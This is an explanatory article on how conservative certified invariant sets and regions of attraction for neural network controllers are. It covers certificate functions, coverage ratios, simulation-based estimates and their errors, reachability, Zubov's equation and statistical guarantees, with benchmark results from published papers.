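# How conservative certified invariant sets of learned controllers are compared with their true safe regions

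## What are a certified invariant set and a true safe region?

A certified invariant set is a region of states from which a mathematical proof guarantees that a controlled machine stays safe forever. Researchers look for such regions because engineers now train neural networks to steer drones, vehicles and robot arms, and a network that passes every test may still fail from an untested starting point. The proof usually covers only some of the starting points that are actually safe. An engineer who relies on it has to keep the machine inside the certified set, or hand control to a backup when the machine is about to leave, so a set that is much too small reduces performance even when the proof is correct.

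### A pendulum and its closed loop

The inverted pendulum is the usual first example. A motor at the pivot tries to hold a rod upright against gravity. Two numbers describe the rod at any moment, its angle θ from the vertical and its angular velocity θ̇, and together they form the state x. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, use the equation

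ml²θ̈ = mgl sin θ + τ − 0.1θ̇,

where m is the rod's mass, l its length, g gravity and τ the motor's torque. They advance it in steps of 0.05 seconds, which gives a rule x⁺ = f(x, u): the present state x and the control input u determine the next state x⁺.

The motor's torque limit determines the angles from which it can lift a resting rod directly upright. Gravity pulls on the rod with torque mgl sin θ. In Ledesma Martin and Pauli's set-up, mgl is about 0.74 Nm and the motor delivers up to 6 Nm, roughly eight times as much, so it can lift the rod from any angle. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) also includes a pendulum whose motor delivers at most mgl/3. That motor can't lift a resting rod directly upright once it is more than about 19 degrees from the upright position, where sin θ exceeds one third, so the controller has to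 let the rod fall and swing it up from below.

A policy π, here a small neural network, maps the state to a torque. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's policies have 177 parameters. Yang, Dai and colleagues clip the network's output at the motor's limits and shift it so that at the upright position the policy outputs exactly the torque that keeps the rod there. With the policy fixed, each state has a single successor, x⁺ = f(x, π(x)). The plant and policy together form the closed loop.

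Safety is expressed as a constraint h(x) ≤ 0 that the state x must satisfy at every step. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) includes a pendulum task in which the constraint keeps the angle between a lower and an upper bound. The pendulum can satisfy the constraint now and still be certain to violate it later, for instance if it is moving outwards too fast for the motor to stop it in time. Checking only the present state is therefore not enough, and checking every future state one by one would never end.

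A set S is invariant if the closed loop never leaves it: f(x, π(x)) lies in S for every x in S. If every state in S also satisfies the constraint, then every trajectory that starts in S is safe at all times. Both conditions involve at most one step, and safety at later steps follows by induction. The step must be one of the whole closed loop. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, distinguish step-wise verification, which checks a single decision of the network in isolation, from multi-step verification, which includes the plant's response. They note that a policy can pass step-wise verification everywhere and still drift into a violation as errors compound. Following the closed loop for a fixed number of steps is not enough either. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled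 Systems*, note that finite-time guarantees do not readily extend to infinite time, and that the error in such computations accumulates around the loop.

### How a certificate function yields an invariant set

One can propose an invariant set directly. Harapanahalli and colleagues take a box of states and bound the motion of the closed loop on each face. If the motion never points outwards, no trajectory that starts in the box can leave it. Boxes fit many systems badly, so they turn to slanted boxes.

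Most work on learned controllers trains a certificate function V alongside the policy. V assigns a number to each state, and the candidate set is a sublevel set, {x : V(x) ≤ c}, for some threshold c. In the commonest case V is a Lyapunov function: it is zero at the equilibrium (the upright rod at rest), positive everywhere else, and it satisfies the decrease condition

V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x)

at every state other than the equilibrium in a bounded region, the training box. V behaves like the energy of a system with friction. Yang, Dai and colleagues ask for slightly more, namely that V shrink by at least a fixed fraction κ at each step.

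The decrease condition alone does not keep a trajectory in the training box. From a state near the edge, the closed loop might jump outside the box, where nothing has been checked and V might not decrease. The choice of c prevents this. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's version of the argument is as follows.

Let X be the training box, and let X_outer be a somewhat larger box that contains every state the closed loop can reach from X in one step. Let c* be the smallest value of V on the shell between the two boxes, choose any c below c*, and let R be the part of X where V(x) < c. For any x in R, the decrease condition gives V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) < c, where x⁺ is the next state. Since V is at least c* on the shell, x⁺ can't be there and must be in X. Because V(x⁺) < c, x⁺ is also in R. The same argument applies at every later step, so the trajectory never leaves R.

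V keeps decreasing along trajectories from R, so they also converge to the equilibrium. R is therefore part of the region of attraction, the set of all states from which the closed loop converges.

Yang, Dai and colleagues use a variant in which the sublevel set need not fit inside the box. Their set S is the part of the sublevel set inside the box, and they prove separately that the next state from any point of S is still in the box. At every point of the box, either V must decrease and the next state must stay in the box, or V must be at or above the threshold, which puts the point outside S.

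If only safety matters, and not convergence, weaker conditions are enough. Yang, Hu and colleagues require only that V(x) ≤ 0 imply h(x) ≤ 0 and V(x⁺) ≤ 0. V may rise and fall inside the set as long as it stays at or below zero. Barrier functions, the other common type of certificate, also define a safe set this way, usually with a somewhat stricter condition near the boundary.

### Why the certified set is an inner approximation

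A verifier is sound if it never accepts a false condition. If a sound verifier accepts the conditions above, every state in the set is safe. The set therefore lies inside the true safe region, which consists of all states from which the given policy keeps the system within its constraints forever. Control theorists call such a set an inner approximation.

The certified set need not contain the whole true safe region. The union of two invariant sets is again invariant, so among all the invariant sets that satisfy the constraints there is a largest, which is the true safe region. The V produced by training normally defines a smaller set. A better verifier does not by itself remove this gap. The method of Yang, Hu and colleagues is complete as well as sound, apart from rounding errors and a boundary case, so any candidate it rejects is in fact invalid. They still note that a verified set may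 only under-approximate the policy's largest safe region, because many different sets satisfy the same two conditions.

The true safe region can be described exactly in the same form. Yang, Hu and colleagues define V^π(x) as the largest value that h takes along the trajectory from x, so the true safe region is the set of states where V^π(x) ≤ 0. However, a network trained to imitate V^π has no guarantee and may count unsafe states as safe. On their two-state double integrator, which models a mass pushed along a line by a force, the region after pre-training was larger than the true one, and it fell inside the true region only after the later stages of training and verification.

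Soundness guarantees also have limits. Yang, Hu and colleagues replace nonlinear plants with neural networks fitted to them, so their proofs apply to the fitted networks rather than the original plants. Ledesma Martin and Pauli exclude a tiny neighbourhood of the equilibrium, where the decrease in V approaches zero and numerical checks become unreliable. Their proof therefore shows that the rod ends up close to upright, not that it converges to the upright position.

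Software errors do worse damage. Yang, Dai and colleagues found one in the public code of a rival method, discrete-time neural Lyapunov control, for a six-state aircraft model. The code should have skipped only the states whose coordinates are all below 0.1 in absolute value, which fill about a millionth of a box that extends to 1 in every direction. It took a minimum where it needed a maximum, so it skipped every state with at least one coordinate below 0.1, which is nearly half the box. After its developers corrected the code, it could no longer finish training on the aircraft model.

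### Three reference regions

Papers use three different regions as a comparison to assess how conservative a certified set is, often under overlapping names.

A set certified by a safety proof is naturally compared with the given policy's true safe region, and a set certified by a convergence proof with the policy's region of attraction. Neither region need contain the other. For example, a rod that swings down through the bottom and up the other side may converge even though it broke its angle limit on the way, and a rod that rocks gently about the upright position forever is safe but never converges. Comparing a set certified by a Lyapunov function with the safe region therefore penalizes the set for leaving out states that no Lyapunov function could have included.

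The maximal control-invariant set holds every state from which some controller could keep the system safe, so it does not depend on the policy. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) calls a set control invariant if some admissible feedback law, meaning one that respects the input limits, makes it invariant. *On Training and Evaluation of Neural Network Approaches for Model Predictive Control* (2020) defines the maximal one as the control-invariant set that satisfies the constraints and contains all others that do. For the weak-motored pendulum with a tight angle limit, the motor's capability limits this set, and better training cannot enlarge it.

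Papers use the same terms for different sets. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use "maximum feasible region" for the maximal control-invariant set, while Yang, Hu and colleagues use it for the largest safe region of one particular policy. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) calls any set of states that converge a region of attraction, whether or not the set is invariant, and calls the set of all such states the "maximal" region of attraction. Yang, Dai and colleagues use "region of attraction" to mean the largest one. *Provably-Stable Neural Network-Based Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses the term for the states from which the trajectory stays inside the operating region, which is the definition of a safe region. This does little harm there, because the paper's controller guarantees stability as long as the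 state stays in the operating region, but it would be misleading elsewhere.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues observe that a given policy's safe region is always a subset of the maximal one: if this policy keeps a state safe, then some policy does. For a certified safe set S, a policy's true safe region X^π and the maximal control-invariant set X*, this gives S ⊆ X^π ⊆ X*, and the volumes satisfy

vol(S) / vol(X*) = [vol(S) / vol(X^π)] × [vol(X^π) / vol(X*)].

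The first factor on the right measures how conservative the proof is, and the second measures how weak the policy is. Comparing the certified set with X* gives only their product. For example, if the proof covers 80% of the policy's true safe region and that region covers half of X*, the comparison gives 40%. From that figure alone, a reader can't tell whether to improve the proof or the policy.

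Comparing a certified set with the policy's own safe region can also be misleading. Yang, Dai and colleagues, like many others, train the policy and certificate together, explicitly aiming for a large certified set. Joint training can still produce an overly cautious policy that is easy to verify but has a small safe region, and the certified set would fill much of that region. Both comparisons are therefore useful, and a paper that reports only one should specify which.

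### The coverage ratio

The coverage ratio is the volume of the certified set divided by the volume of the reference region. If the proof is sound and the reference matches, the ratio lies between 0 and 1. The ratio for an unverified set, like the pre-trained one on the double integrator, can exceed 1.

A toy example from Yang, Dai and colleagues shows how much measured coverage depends on choices unrelated to the controller. The system is x⁺ = x + 0.1u in two dimensions with policy u = −x, so each step shrinks the state by a tenth. V is the squared distance from the origin, and the training box is the square [−1, 1]². The largest sublevel set of V that fits inside the square is the unit disc, with area π. A newer construction, which cuts the sublevel set off at the edges of the square, certifies the whole square, with area 4. The same policy and V therefore cover 79% of the box with the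 older construction and 100% with the newer one. The true region of attraction is the entire plane, so any bounded set covers a zero fraction of it. A coverage ratio makes sense only against a bounded reference set, often the part of the true region inside some box, and the choice of box then affects the ratio.

Volume ratios also can't be compared directly between systems with different numbers of state dimensions. If a certified set has the same shape as the true region and reaches nine tenths of the way to its boundary in every direction, it covers 81% of the area in two dimensions, 53% of the volume in six and 28% in twelve. A proof for a drone may therefore be as tight in each direction as one for a pendulum, even if its ratio is much lower.

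Neither volume usually has a closed formula, so researchers estimate them from grids or random samples of states, with errors of their own.

### Verifiers and test plants

Four kinds of verifier do most of the proving.

- A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver searches for a state that satisfies the negation of the certificate's conditions, written as a logical formula over real numbers, and if it can show that there is none the conditions hold.
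- Mixed-integer programming encodes each on-off neuron of the network with a yes-or-no variable and then computes, for one cell of the training box at a time, an upper bound on the change in V over a step, which has to come out negative.
- Bound propagation pushes upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer, and branch and bound splits the region into smaller cells wherever those bounds are too loose to decide.
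- Sum-of-squares programming applies to polynomial systems and tries to write the required inequality as a sum of squared polynomials, which can never be negative.

According to Yang, Dai and colleagues, SMT solvers struggle when the policy, dynamics and certificate are combined in complicated ways, and mixed-integer solvers need the plant in piecewise-linear form. Ledesma Martin and Pauli meet the piecewise-linear requirement by enclosing the nonlinear dynamics between linear bounds on every cell. Yang, Dai and colleagues use α,β-CROWN, a bound-propagation tool that runs on graphics processors. Sum-of-squares programming is older than the neural methods and often serves as their baseline. For example, *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2023) verifies neural Lyapunov functions with an SMT solver and compares them with sum-of-squares ones.

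The same few plants recur as tests.

| Plant | State dimensions | What the state holds |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | two coupled variables, no controller |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | angle and angular velocity |
| Path tracking | 2 | a vehicle's distance and heading errors relative to a circular path |
| Cart-pole | 4 | cart position, pole angle and their velocities |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | horizontal and vertical position, tilt and their velocities |
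| 3D quadrotor | 12 | position, orientation and their velocities |

The reversed Van der Pol oscillator has no neural controller, so it serves only as a benchmark for the proof methods. Its equations are ẋ₁ = −x₂ and ẋ₂ = x₁ − (1 − x₁²)x₂. Trajectories that start inside a certain closed curve spiral in to the origin, those that start outside it diverge, and those that start on it stay on it. The region of attraction is therefore the inside of the curve, which is easy to compute accurately. That is presumably part of why papers such as *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2023) use the oscillator as a test case.

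Plants with the same name can differ considerably. The "quadrotor" in the benchmark of Yang, Hu and colleagues drops the horizontal position and velocity, leaving four states. Earlier neural methods mostly tested the pendulum with a maximum torque of about 8 mgl, which is a much easier problem than with mgl/3. When the controller sees only part of the state, the estimation error becomes part of the state to verify. For example, if the controller measures the pendulum's angle and has to estimate its velocity, the two-dimensional pendulum becomes a four-dimensional verification problem.

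## How is the true region measured, and how far can the measurement be trusted?

Most researchers estimate the volume of the true safe region by simulation.

### Simulating and counting

The usual estimate takes four steps.

1. Choose a box of initial states.
2. Draw N states from the box at random, or lay a regular grid over it.
3. Run the closed loop from each state for a fixed time T, and label the state safe or unsafe.
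4. Multiply the share of safe states by the volume of the box.

If 4,000 of 10,000 states sampled from a box of area 20 are safe, the region's estimated area is 0.4 × 20 = 8. People who study networks of coupled dynamical units use the same method. *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability* (2016) distinguishes basin stability, the chance that a randomly perturbed state returns to equilibrium, from survivability, the chance that it stays within a desirable region during the simulation. Basin stability corresponds to the region of attraction and survivability to the safe region.

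Each run either succeeds or fails, like a coin toss, so if a share p of N runs succeeds, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/N). In the example this is about 0.5 percentage points, which puts the area between 7.8 and 8.2 at 95% confidence. *Basins of attraction in forced systems with time-varying dissipation* (2014) tabulates such intervals. The estimate for a region that fills 10% of the box is within 0.59 points with 10,000 runs and within 0.06 points with a million, so a hundred times as many runs make it ten times as precise. The error is larger relative to the region's size when the region is small. For one that fills 0.5% of the box, the error with 10,000 runs is 0.14 points, more than a quarter of the region's volume. This matters when someone measures a tiny certified set by counting samples.

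The number of state dimensions does not appear in the formula. *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017) notes this advantage but adds that the time per run still grows at least linearly with dimension. A grid with 100 points per axis, by contrast, needs 10,000 runs for the pendulum and a trillion for the six-state planar quadrotor.

One random sample can also be used to estimate both volumes in the ratio. If 4,000 of the sampled states are safe and 3,000 of those lie in the certified set, the estimated coverage is 75%, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

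### Errors in the labels

The sampling error is easy to compute and usually small. Wrong labels are a bigger worry, because no formula gives their number.

A simulation that stops at time T can't show what happens later, and the direction of the resulting error depends on how states are labeled. If a state counts as safe when the constraint holds up to T, some states that fail later are included, so the estimated region is too large and a certified set looks more conservative than it is. If a state counts only when its trajectory has come close to the equilibrium by T, slow trajectories are treated as failures, which makes the region too small and the certified set look less conservative than it is. This convergence label can also err in the other direction, because a trajectory may come close and then settle into a small oscillation that never dies out. Doubling T and counting the labels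 that change is an easy check for these errors, but it isn't conclusive.

The integration step is another source of error. A simulator replaces continuous motion with short steps and makes a small error at each, which can carry a trajectory near the region's boundary to the wrong side. If the boundary is smooth, this can affect only a thin layer of states. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (2016) reports that when the boundary is fractal, the outcome of a single trajectory can't be computed reliably, but the estimated share of states in the region is still reliable. When the region is riddled, meaning that points with a different outcome lie arbitrarily close to every point in it, rounding errors were as large as the sampling error or larger. The safe region of a neural policy isn't guaranteed to have a smooth boundary, so it is worth repeating the count with half the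 step.

When a paper defines the plant in discrete time, as Ledesma Martin and Pauli do for their pendulum, simulating the plant introduces no integration error. The measured region is that of the discrete model, though, and the physical pendulum's region may differ slightly.

The estimate also depends on the box from which states are sampled. If the true region extends beyond the box, the count covers only the part inside. If the box is much larger than the region, few samples land in the region and the relative error grows. A share such as "58% of states converge" is hard to interpret without the box's bounds.

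### A certified core inside a simulated region

Fici, Wahby and colleagues (2026), in *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator*, found a way to remove most of the guesswork from the convergence label. Their plant is a small robot that balances on two wheels, and its four states are position, speed, pitch angle and pitch rate. None of their three controllers is neural, so the results are used here only for comparison. One is a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a linear feedback law that minimizes a quadratic cost, clipped at the motor's 2.2 volts. The other two are forms of model predictive control (MPC), which solves an optimization problem over the next 20 steps at every sampling instant.

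They first proved convergence for the LQR by splitting the closed loop into a linear part and a nonlinear remainder. They bounded the radius of a ball in which the remainder is too small to stop a quadratic function xᵀPx from decreasing. The largest sublevel set of that function inside the ball is invariant, and every trajectory in it converges. They then checked that this set lies within the constraints of both MPC controllers. Where no constraints are active, MPC gives the same input as the LQR, so the proof also applies to both MPC controllers.

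Next they simulated 5,000 initial states for 20 seconds each and counted a state as converging only if its trajectory entered the certified set. Trajectories inside that set are proven to converge, so a positive label is correct except for integration error. The test can miss only converging states that take more than 20 seconds to reach the set.

For all three controllers, 58.48% of the states reached the certified set, with a sampling error of about 1.4 points at 95% confidence. This figure covers only a three-dimensional slice of the four-dimensional region, with the robot's position fixed at zero, speeds up to 1 m/s, pitch angles up to 1.5 rad and pitch rates up to 1.5 rad/s. Fici and colleagues call the certified set very small but don't give its volume, so readers can't calculate a coverage ratio from the study's proof and simulation.

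They also tried the LQR on the physical robot while it tracked a constant speed. The robot recovered from a pitch of 0.21 rad and a pitch rate of 1.5 rad/s, but fell from 0.5 rad and 2.6 rad/s. They consider both outcomes consistent with the estimated region. But the pitch rate of 2.6 rad/s is well outside the sampled box, so the simulations had not covered the state from which the robot fell.

### What 10,000 clean runs leave open

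When every run succeeds, the standard error formula gives zero, even though the estimate is still uncertain. *Deciphering the imprint* therefore uses the Agresti–Coull correction, which adds a few imaginary successes and failures (about two of each for a 95% interval) before computing the share of successes.

A simpler bound applies when no run fails. If N independent random states all pass, the failing fraction of the volume is below about 3/N at 95% confidence. This is because a failing fraction of 3/N would produce N clean runs with probability (1 − 3/N)^N, which is close to e⁻³, or 5%. With 10,000 clean runs, up to about 0.03% of the volume may still fail. Similarly, if all 5,000 of the robot's labels agreed between two controllers, the controllers would differ on less than about 0.06% of the sampled slice, at the same confidence.

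The bound does not prove safety, because an invariant set must hold at every point and the bound allows some points to fail. In a square of side 2, an unsafe strip 0.0006 thick that runs the full width takes up only 0.03% of the area. The bound also applies to states drawn uniformly, whereas a working robot visits some states far more often than others, and a gust of wind may push it into the strip that the samples missed. More runs lower the bound but never bring it to zero, and lowering it to one in a million takes three million runs without a failure.

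The gap hardly matters when measuring a reference region, since 0.03% of the volume barely changes a coverage ratio. It does matter when someone offers clean runs in place of a certificate.

### Volume in many dimensions

High dimension makes both the ratios and the samples harder to interpret. The table gives three effects, all of them plain geometry.

| State dimensions | Share of the true extent that a set reaches in every direction when it covers 50% of the volume | Share of a box filled by a ball that touches all its walls | Side of a cube that holds 0.03% of the box, as a share of the box's side |
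|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 79% | 1.7% |
| 6 | 89% | 8.1% | 26% |
| 12 | 94% | 0.033% | 51% |

The second column takes the n-th root of the volume ratio to undo the shrinkage described earlier. In twelve dimensions, a set that covers half the true region's volume can reach 94% of the way to the boundary. The conversion assumes that the two sets have the same shape, which they rarely do, but it is fairer than comparing the raw percentages.

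The third column shows that sampling error can depend on dimension indirectly, because the formula depends on p, which can fall sharply as dimension grows. In twelve dimensions, a round safe region that reaches the wall of the box along every axis fills 0.033% of the box, because nearly all the box's volume is in its corners. About three of 10,000 random states would land in the region, too few for a useful estimate. Researchers can shrink the box around the region or sample from an ellipsoid, but they first need a rough idea of the region's shape.

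The last column shows that 10,000 runs without a failure give little assurance of safety for a 3D quadrotor. Up to 0.03% of the box could still be unsafe, which is enough for a single unsafe cube half as wide as the box in every direction. In two dimensions, a square covering 0.03% of the box would be less than 2% as wide as the box.

Horibe and colleagues, whose work Fici and colleagues review, measure the size of a region of attraction by the shortest distance from the equilibrium to the region's boundary. This distance has a direct meaning in any dimension, but it doesn't measure how much further the region extends in other directions.

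### Computing the region instead of sampling it

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the safe region on a grid. It works with the function V^π that Yang, Hu and colleagues use, the largest value the constraint function h takes along a trajectory. In discrete time the computation starts from V₀ = h at every grid point and repeats the update

V_{k+1}(x) = max{ h(x), V_k(f(x, π(x))) }.

The next state usually falls between grid points, so the computer interpolates its value. After k rounds, the set where V_k ≤ 0 contains the states that stay safe for k steps. This set shrinks towards the true safe region as k grows, and running the computation until the values stop changing removes the finite-horizon error. Replacing the second term with its minimum over all admissible inputs gives the maximal control-invariant set instead, so one program can compute the volumes of both regions.

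The interpolation error remains, and it can go in either direction. The grid can miss a strip of unsafe states narrower than one cell. States that leave the grid also need an assigned value, so the result still depends on the box the grid covers. Under mild conditions, the result approaches the true region as the grid gets finer, but memory soon runs out. With 100 points per axis and eight bytes per value, a four-state cart-pole needs 0.8 gigabytes and a six-state quadrotor needs 8 terabytes. A twelve-state quadrotor needs 10²⁴ values, which is more than any computer can store.

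Zubov's equation gives an exact description of the region of attraction. Let ω(x) be a function that is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium, such as |x|², and let V(x) be its integral along the trajectory from x. Under mild assumptions V(x) is finite exactly when the trajectory converges. It grows to infinity at the region's boundary, so no finite threshold captures the whole region. Zubov's method squeezes V into the range from 0 to 1, for instance with W = 1 − exp(−αV), and the region of attraction is then exactly the set where W < 1. With this choice W satisfies

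Ẇ = −α ω(x) (1 − W),

where Ẇ is the rate of change of W along a trajectory. Liu and colleagues work through the scalar system ẋ = −x + x³, which converges to 0 from any start between −1 and 1. With ω = x² and α = 2 the solution is W = x². It reaches 1 at exactly ±1.

Most systems have no such closed-form solution. Liu and colleagues train a neural network on 300,000 random points to satisfy the equation approximately. They prove that a function whose error in the equation is small everywhere stays close to the true W, but training measures the error only at the sampled points. The set where the network's output is below 1 may therefore include points outside the true region and miss points inside it. To get a guarantee, they check the network with an SMT solver, which verifies only lower thresholds, 0.898 for the reversed Van der Pol oscillator and 0.640 for a stiffer version.

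The solver needed about 16 minutes for the ordinary oscillator and almost 13 hours for a system of ten weakly coupled oscillators with 20 states in all. The larger verification was possible only because the oscillators were verified piece by piece. None of these systems has a neural controller.

Both methods leave it unclear whether the reference region is too large or too small. An outer approximation contains the whole true region, so it can't be too small. *Controller design and region of attraction estimation for nonlinear dynamical systems* (Korda, Henrion and Jones, 2014) computes a set that provably contains every state from which some admissible controller can reach a target without breaking the constraints. The paper looks for a polynomial v that is at least 1 on the target and at least −1 on the whole constraint set, and whose rate of change under any admissible input never exceeds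 βv, for a fixed β > 0. If a trajectory from x₀ reaches the target at time τ, then 1 ≤ v(x(τ)) ≤ e^{βτ}v(x₀), so v(x₀) > 0. The set where v > 0 therefore contains every state that can reach the target. Minimizing the integral of v tightens that set, and the search is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimization problem that standard solvers handle.

An outer approximation is the only kind of reference that yields a guaranteed bound on coverage. If a certified set fills 60% of one, it covers at least 60% of the true region, because the true region is no larger than the approximation. Korda and colleagues computed inner and outer sets for a two-state and a three-state plant with polynomial controllers. The inner and outer sets nearly coincide for the two-state plant and are fairly close for the three-state plant. Computing the outer set with polynomials of degree 16 took one second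 for the two-state plant and 54 seconds for the three-state plant.

Computing the outer set is reportedly practical only up to six or eight states, and the dynamics must be polynomial, or at least trigonometric or rational. The outer set doesn't depend on any particular policy, so a comparison with it cannot separate the conservatism of the proof from the weakness of the policy. Even as the polynomial degree grows without limit, the outer sets converge to a set that includes states that can stay within the constraints forever but never reach the target.

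### Statistical guarantees

Sampling can also come with a guarantee. A finite run cannot by itself settle whether a trajectory converges, so Cunis (2023), in *Probabilistic Region-of-Attraction Estimation with Scenario Optimization and Converse Theorems*, first computes a ball of radius r around the equilibrium from which every trajectory provably converges. Cunis then sums the squared distances from the equilibrium over the first p + 1 states of a run. If the sum is below (p + 1)r², at least one of those states must have been inside the ball, since otherwise every term would be at least r², and the trajectory therefore converges. Starting states that fail the test remain undecided, but each one whose trajectory converges passes for some large enough p.

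The method then fits a polynomial to this sum and lowers the threshold until none of N sampled states that failed the test lies inside the estimated region. Scenario optimization, the theory of problems whose constraints come from random samples, bounds the remaining error. With confidence 1 − δ, a random state that fails the test lands inside the estimate with probability at most ε, provided that

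εN ≥ 1.58 ln(1/δ).

The bound has the same form as the 3/N rule and doesn't depend on the number of states or the polynomial's degree. In a two-state test with a clipped linear controller and δ of one in a million, 200 failing samples guarantee an ε of 10.9% and 2,000 guarantee 1.1%. Among 10,000 new test states, the share wrongly included was far lower, averaging 0.40% and 0.04%.

The bound covers only wrongly included states. At every sample size the estimate also left out 4 to 5% of the test states on average, because a polynomial of degree four can't follow the region's shape. In another example, with an MPC controller, raising the degree from two to eight cut the share left out from 11.9% to 1.6%. Higher degrees need much more computation as states are added, because a polynomial of degree four has 15 coefficients in two variables and 1,820 in twelve. Cunis notes that the method suits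 linear plants with neural controllers, though neither example uses one.

*SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, 2026) uses statistics to estimate the largest value that V̇, the rate of change of a candidate Lyapunov function V, takes on a sublevel set of V. If that value is negative, V decreases everywhere on the set. The program runs many noisy searches that climb towards high values of V̇ and keeps the maximum from each block of searches. Under certain conditions, extreme value theory implies that the distribution of these maxima has a finite upper end equal to the true maximum. The program estimates that end, adds a confidence margin, and accepts the set if the result is still negative. A binary search then finds the largest acceptable set.

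The guarantee holds only if the searches have run long enough to reach their long-run distribution and V̇ has isolated peaks and no plateaus. Zanotta and colleagues say that finite runs can't in general confirm the first condition, and they call the result a conditional certificate. Their program also tests whether the data fit the assumed distribution, but passing doesn't prove that the searches found the highest peak.

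The reversed Van der Pol oscillator has a known true region, and an exact sum-of-squares proof certified 95% of its area. With the same function, SCORE's statistical check accepted 83% and gave a weaker guarantee. With a simpler function of its own, SCORE accepted 37%.

SCORE's advantage is speed. Within ten minutes, SMT solvers handled neural certificates for systems with at most 2 to 10 state variables, sum-of-squares programming handled 20, and SCORE handled 500. But the 500-variable system was linear and stable, so it converges from every starting state, and a single matrix equation gives an exact certificate. The test shows that SCORE can run at that size, but not how good its bound would be on a nonlinear plant with a neural policy.

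### What "ROA volume" usually means

Papers on learned certificates often report an "ROA volume". In many cases this is the volume of the certified set, although the name suggests the volume of the true region of attraction. To compute it, researchers lay a grid over the training box, count the points where V(x) ≤ c, and multiply the count by the volume of a cell. The name does fit the definition used by Liu and colleagues, who call any invariant part of the domain of attraction a region of attraction, including a certified set.

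Such a count involves no trajectories, so it can't show how conservative the certificate is. If one method reports twice the ROA volume of another, its certified set is twice as large, but its policy's true region may be three times as large as the other policy's, which would make its certificate the more conservative of the two. Dividing the certified volume by the volume of the training box gives the certified share of the box, which is a coverage ratio only if the whole box is safe. A reader can usually tell from how a paper computed a volume whether it describes the certified set or the true region. A volume computed from V and c alone is that of the certified set, while an estimate of the true region needs simulated trajectories or one of the computations above.

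## How much of the region of attraction do certificates cover?

Few papers divide the volume of a certified set by the volume of the region of attraction. Liu and colleagues do so for three systems, and their certificates cover between 19% and 96% of the region. None of the three has a neural controller, so these figures are only a benchmark for the proof methods. *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (Serry, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies similar systems, most of them with obstacles. *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) certifies a neural controller for a small balancing robot. Both papers plot the certified set beside another region but give no ratio.

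| Source | Plant (states) | Controller | Certificate and verifier | Compared with | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Reversed Van der Pol, μ = 1 (2) | none | neural, dReal | region of attraction | 95.64% |
| | | none | sum of squares, semidefinite program | region of attraction | 94.17% |
| | Reversed Van der Pol, μ = 3 (2) | none | neural, dReal | region of attraction | 85.12% |
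| | | none | sum of squares, semidefinite program | region of attraction | 70.88% |
| | Two-machine power system (2) | none | neural, dReal | region of attraction | 82.52% |
| | | none | sum of squares, semidefinite program | region of attraction | 18.53% |
| Serry and colleagues | Van der Pol and two-machine system with obstacles (2 each) | none | neural, dReal and α,β-CROWN | a quadratic certificate | plotted only |
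| | Two-generator power system (4) | none | neural, α,β-CROWN | a quadratic certificate | plotted only |
| Detailleur and colleagues | Two-wheeled balancing robot (4) | neural | sum of squares, semidefinite program | feasible set of the controller it imitates | plotted only |

dReal is an SMT solver that can handle sines and other non-polynomial functions.

### The oscillator

The parameter μ sets how stiff the Van der Pol equations are. At μ = 1, the neural certificate and the degree-six sum-of-squares polynomial cover nearly the same share of the region of attraction. *LyZNet* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2024), which describes the software behind these results, reports slightly different numbers for the same comparison: 94.78% for the neural certificate and 94.10% for the polynomial. The neural certificate leads by 0.7 percentage points there and by 1.5 in the other paper, so a lead of one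 point means little. Most of the change comes from the neural certificate, since the polynomial's share differs by only 0.07 points.

At μ = 3, the neural certificate covers 14 percentage points more of the true region than the polynomial one in both papers. A larger μ gives the closed curve around the region sharper corners, which the level sets of a degree-six polynomial probably can't follow closely. The gap looks smaller when measured as distance. If each certified set had the same shape as the true region, the neural one would reach 92% of the way to the boundary and the polynomial one 84%.

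Neural certificates don't always cover a larger region than simpler ones. In the LyZNet paper, Liu and colleagues also tried Fossil 2.0, another program that trains and verifies neural certificates, on the oscillator. The region Fossil certified was smaller than the one they verified with a quadratic function.

### Why Zubov's equation helps

Many training methods penalize the network wherever V fails to decrease in the training box. This works only if the box lies inside the region of attraction. On the oscillator, no function can satisfy the decrease condition on a box that contains the closed curve, because a trajectory that starts on the curve returns to its starting point, where V must have the same value as before. The designer must either pick a smaller box in advance, which limits the size of the certified set, or exempt the states above the threshold, as Yang, Dai and colleagues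 do.

Zubov's equation avoids the problem because it has a solution on the whole box. Outside the region of attraction W equals 1 and doesn't change along trajectories, which satisfies the equation. The LyZNet program uses W = tanh(αV), where V is the integral of |x|² along the trajectory, and the equation becomes

Ẇ = −α|x|²(1 − W²).

Both sides are zero where W = 1, so the training box can contain the whole region, and the network learns where the region ends.

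The training loss has three parts:

- the squared error in the equation at random points of the box;
- the squared error on the edge of the box, where W should be 1 at points outside the region of attraction;
- the squared difference between the network and values of W computed by simulation.

The simulated values come from integrating the system from a few thousand starting states (3,000 in LyZNet's sample code). Training therefore uses an estimate of the true region, but the later proof doesn't depend on that estimate. The network for each two-state system has two hidden layers of 30 neurons (about a thousand parameters) and trains in about eight minutes on a 2020 laptop without a graphics processor.

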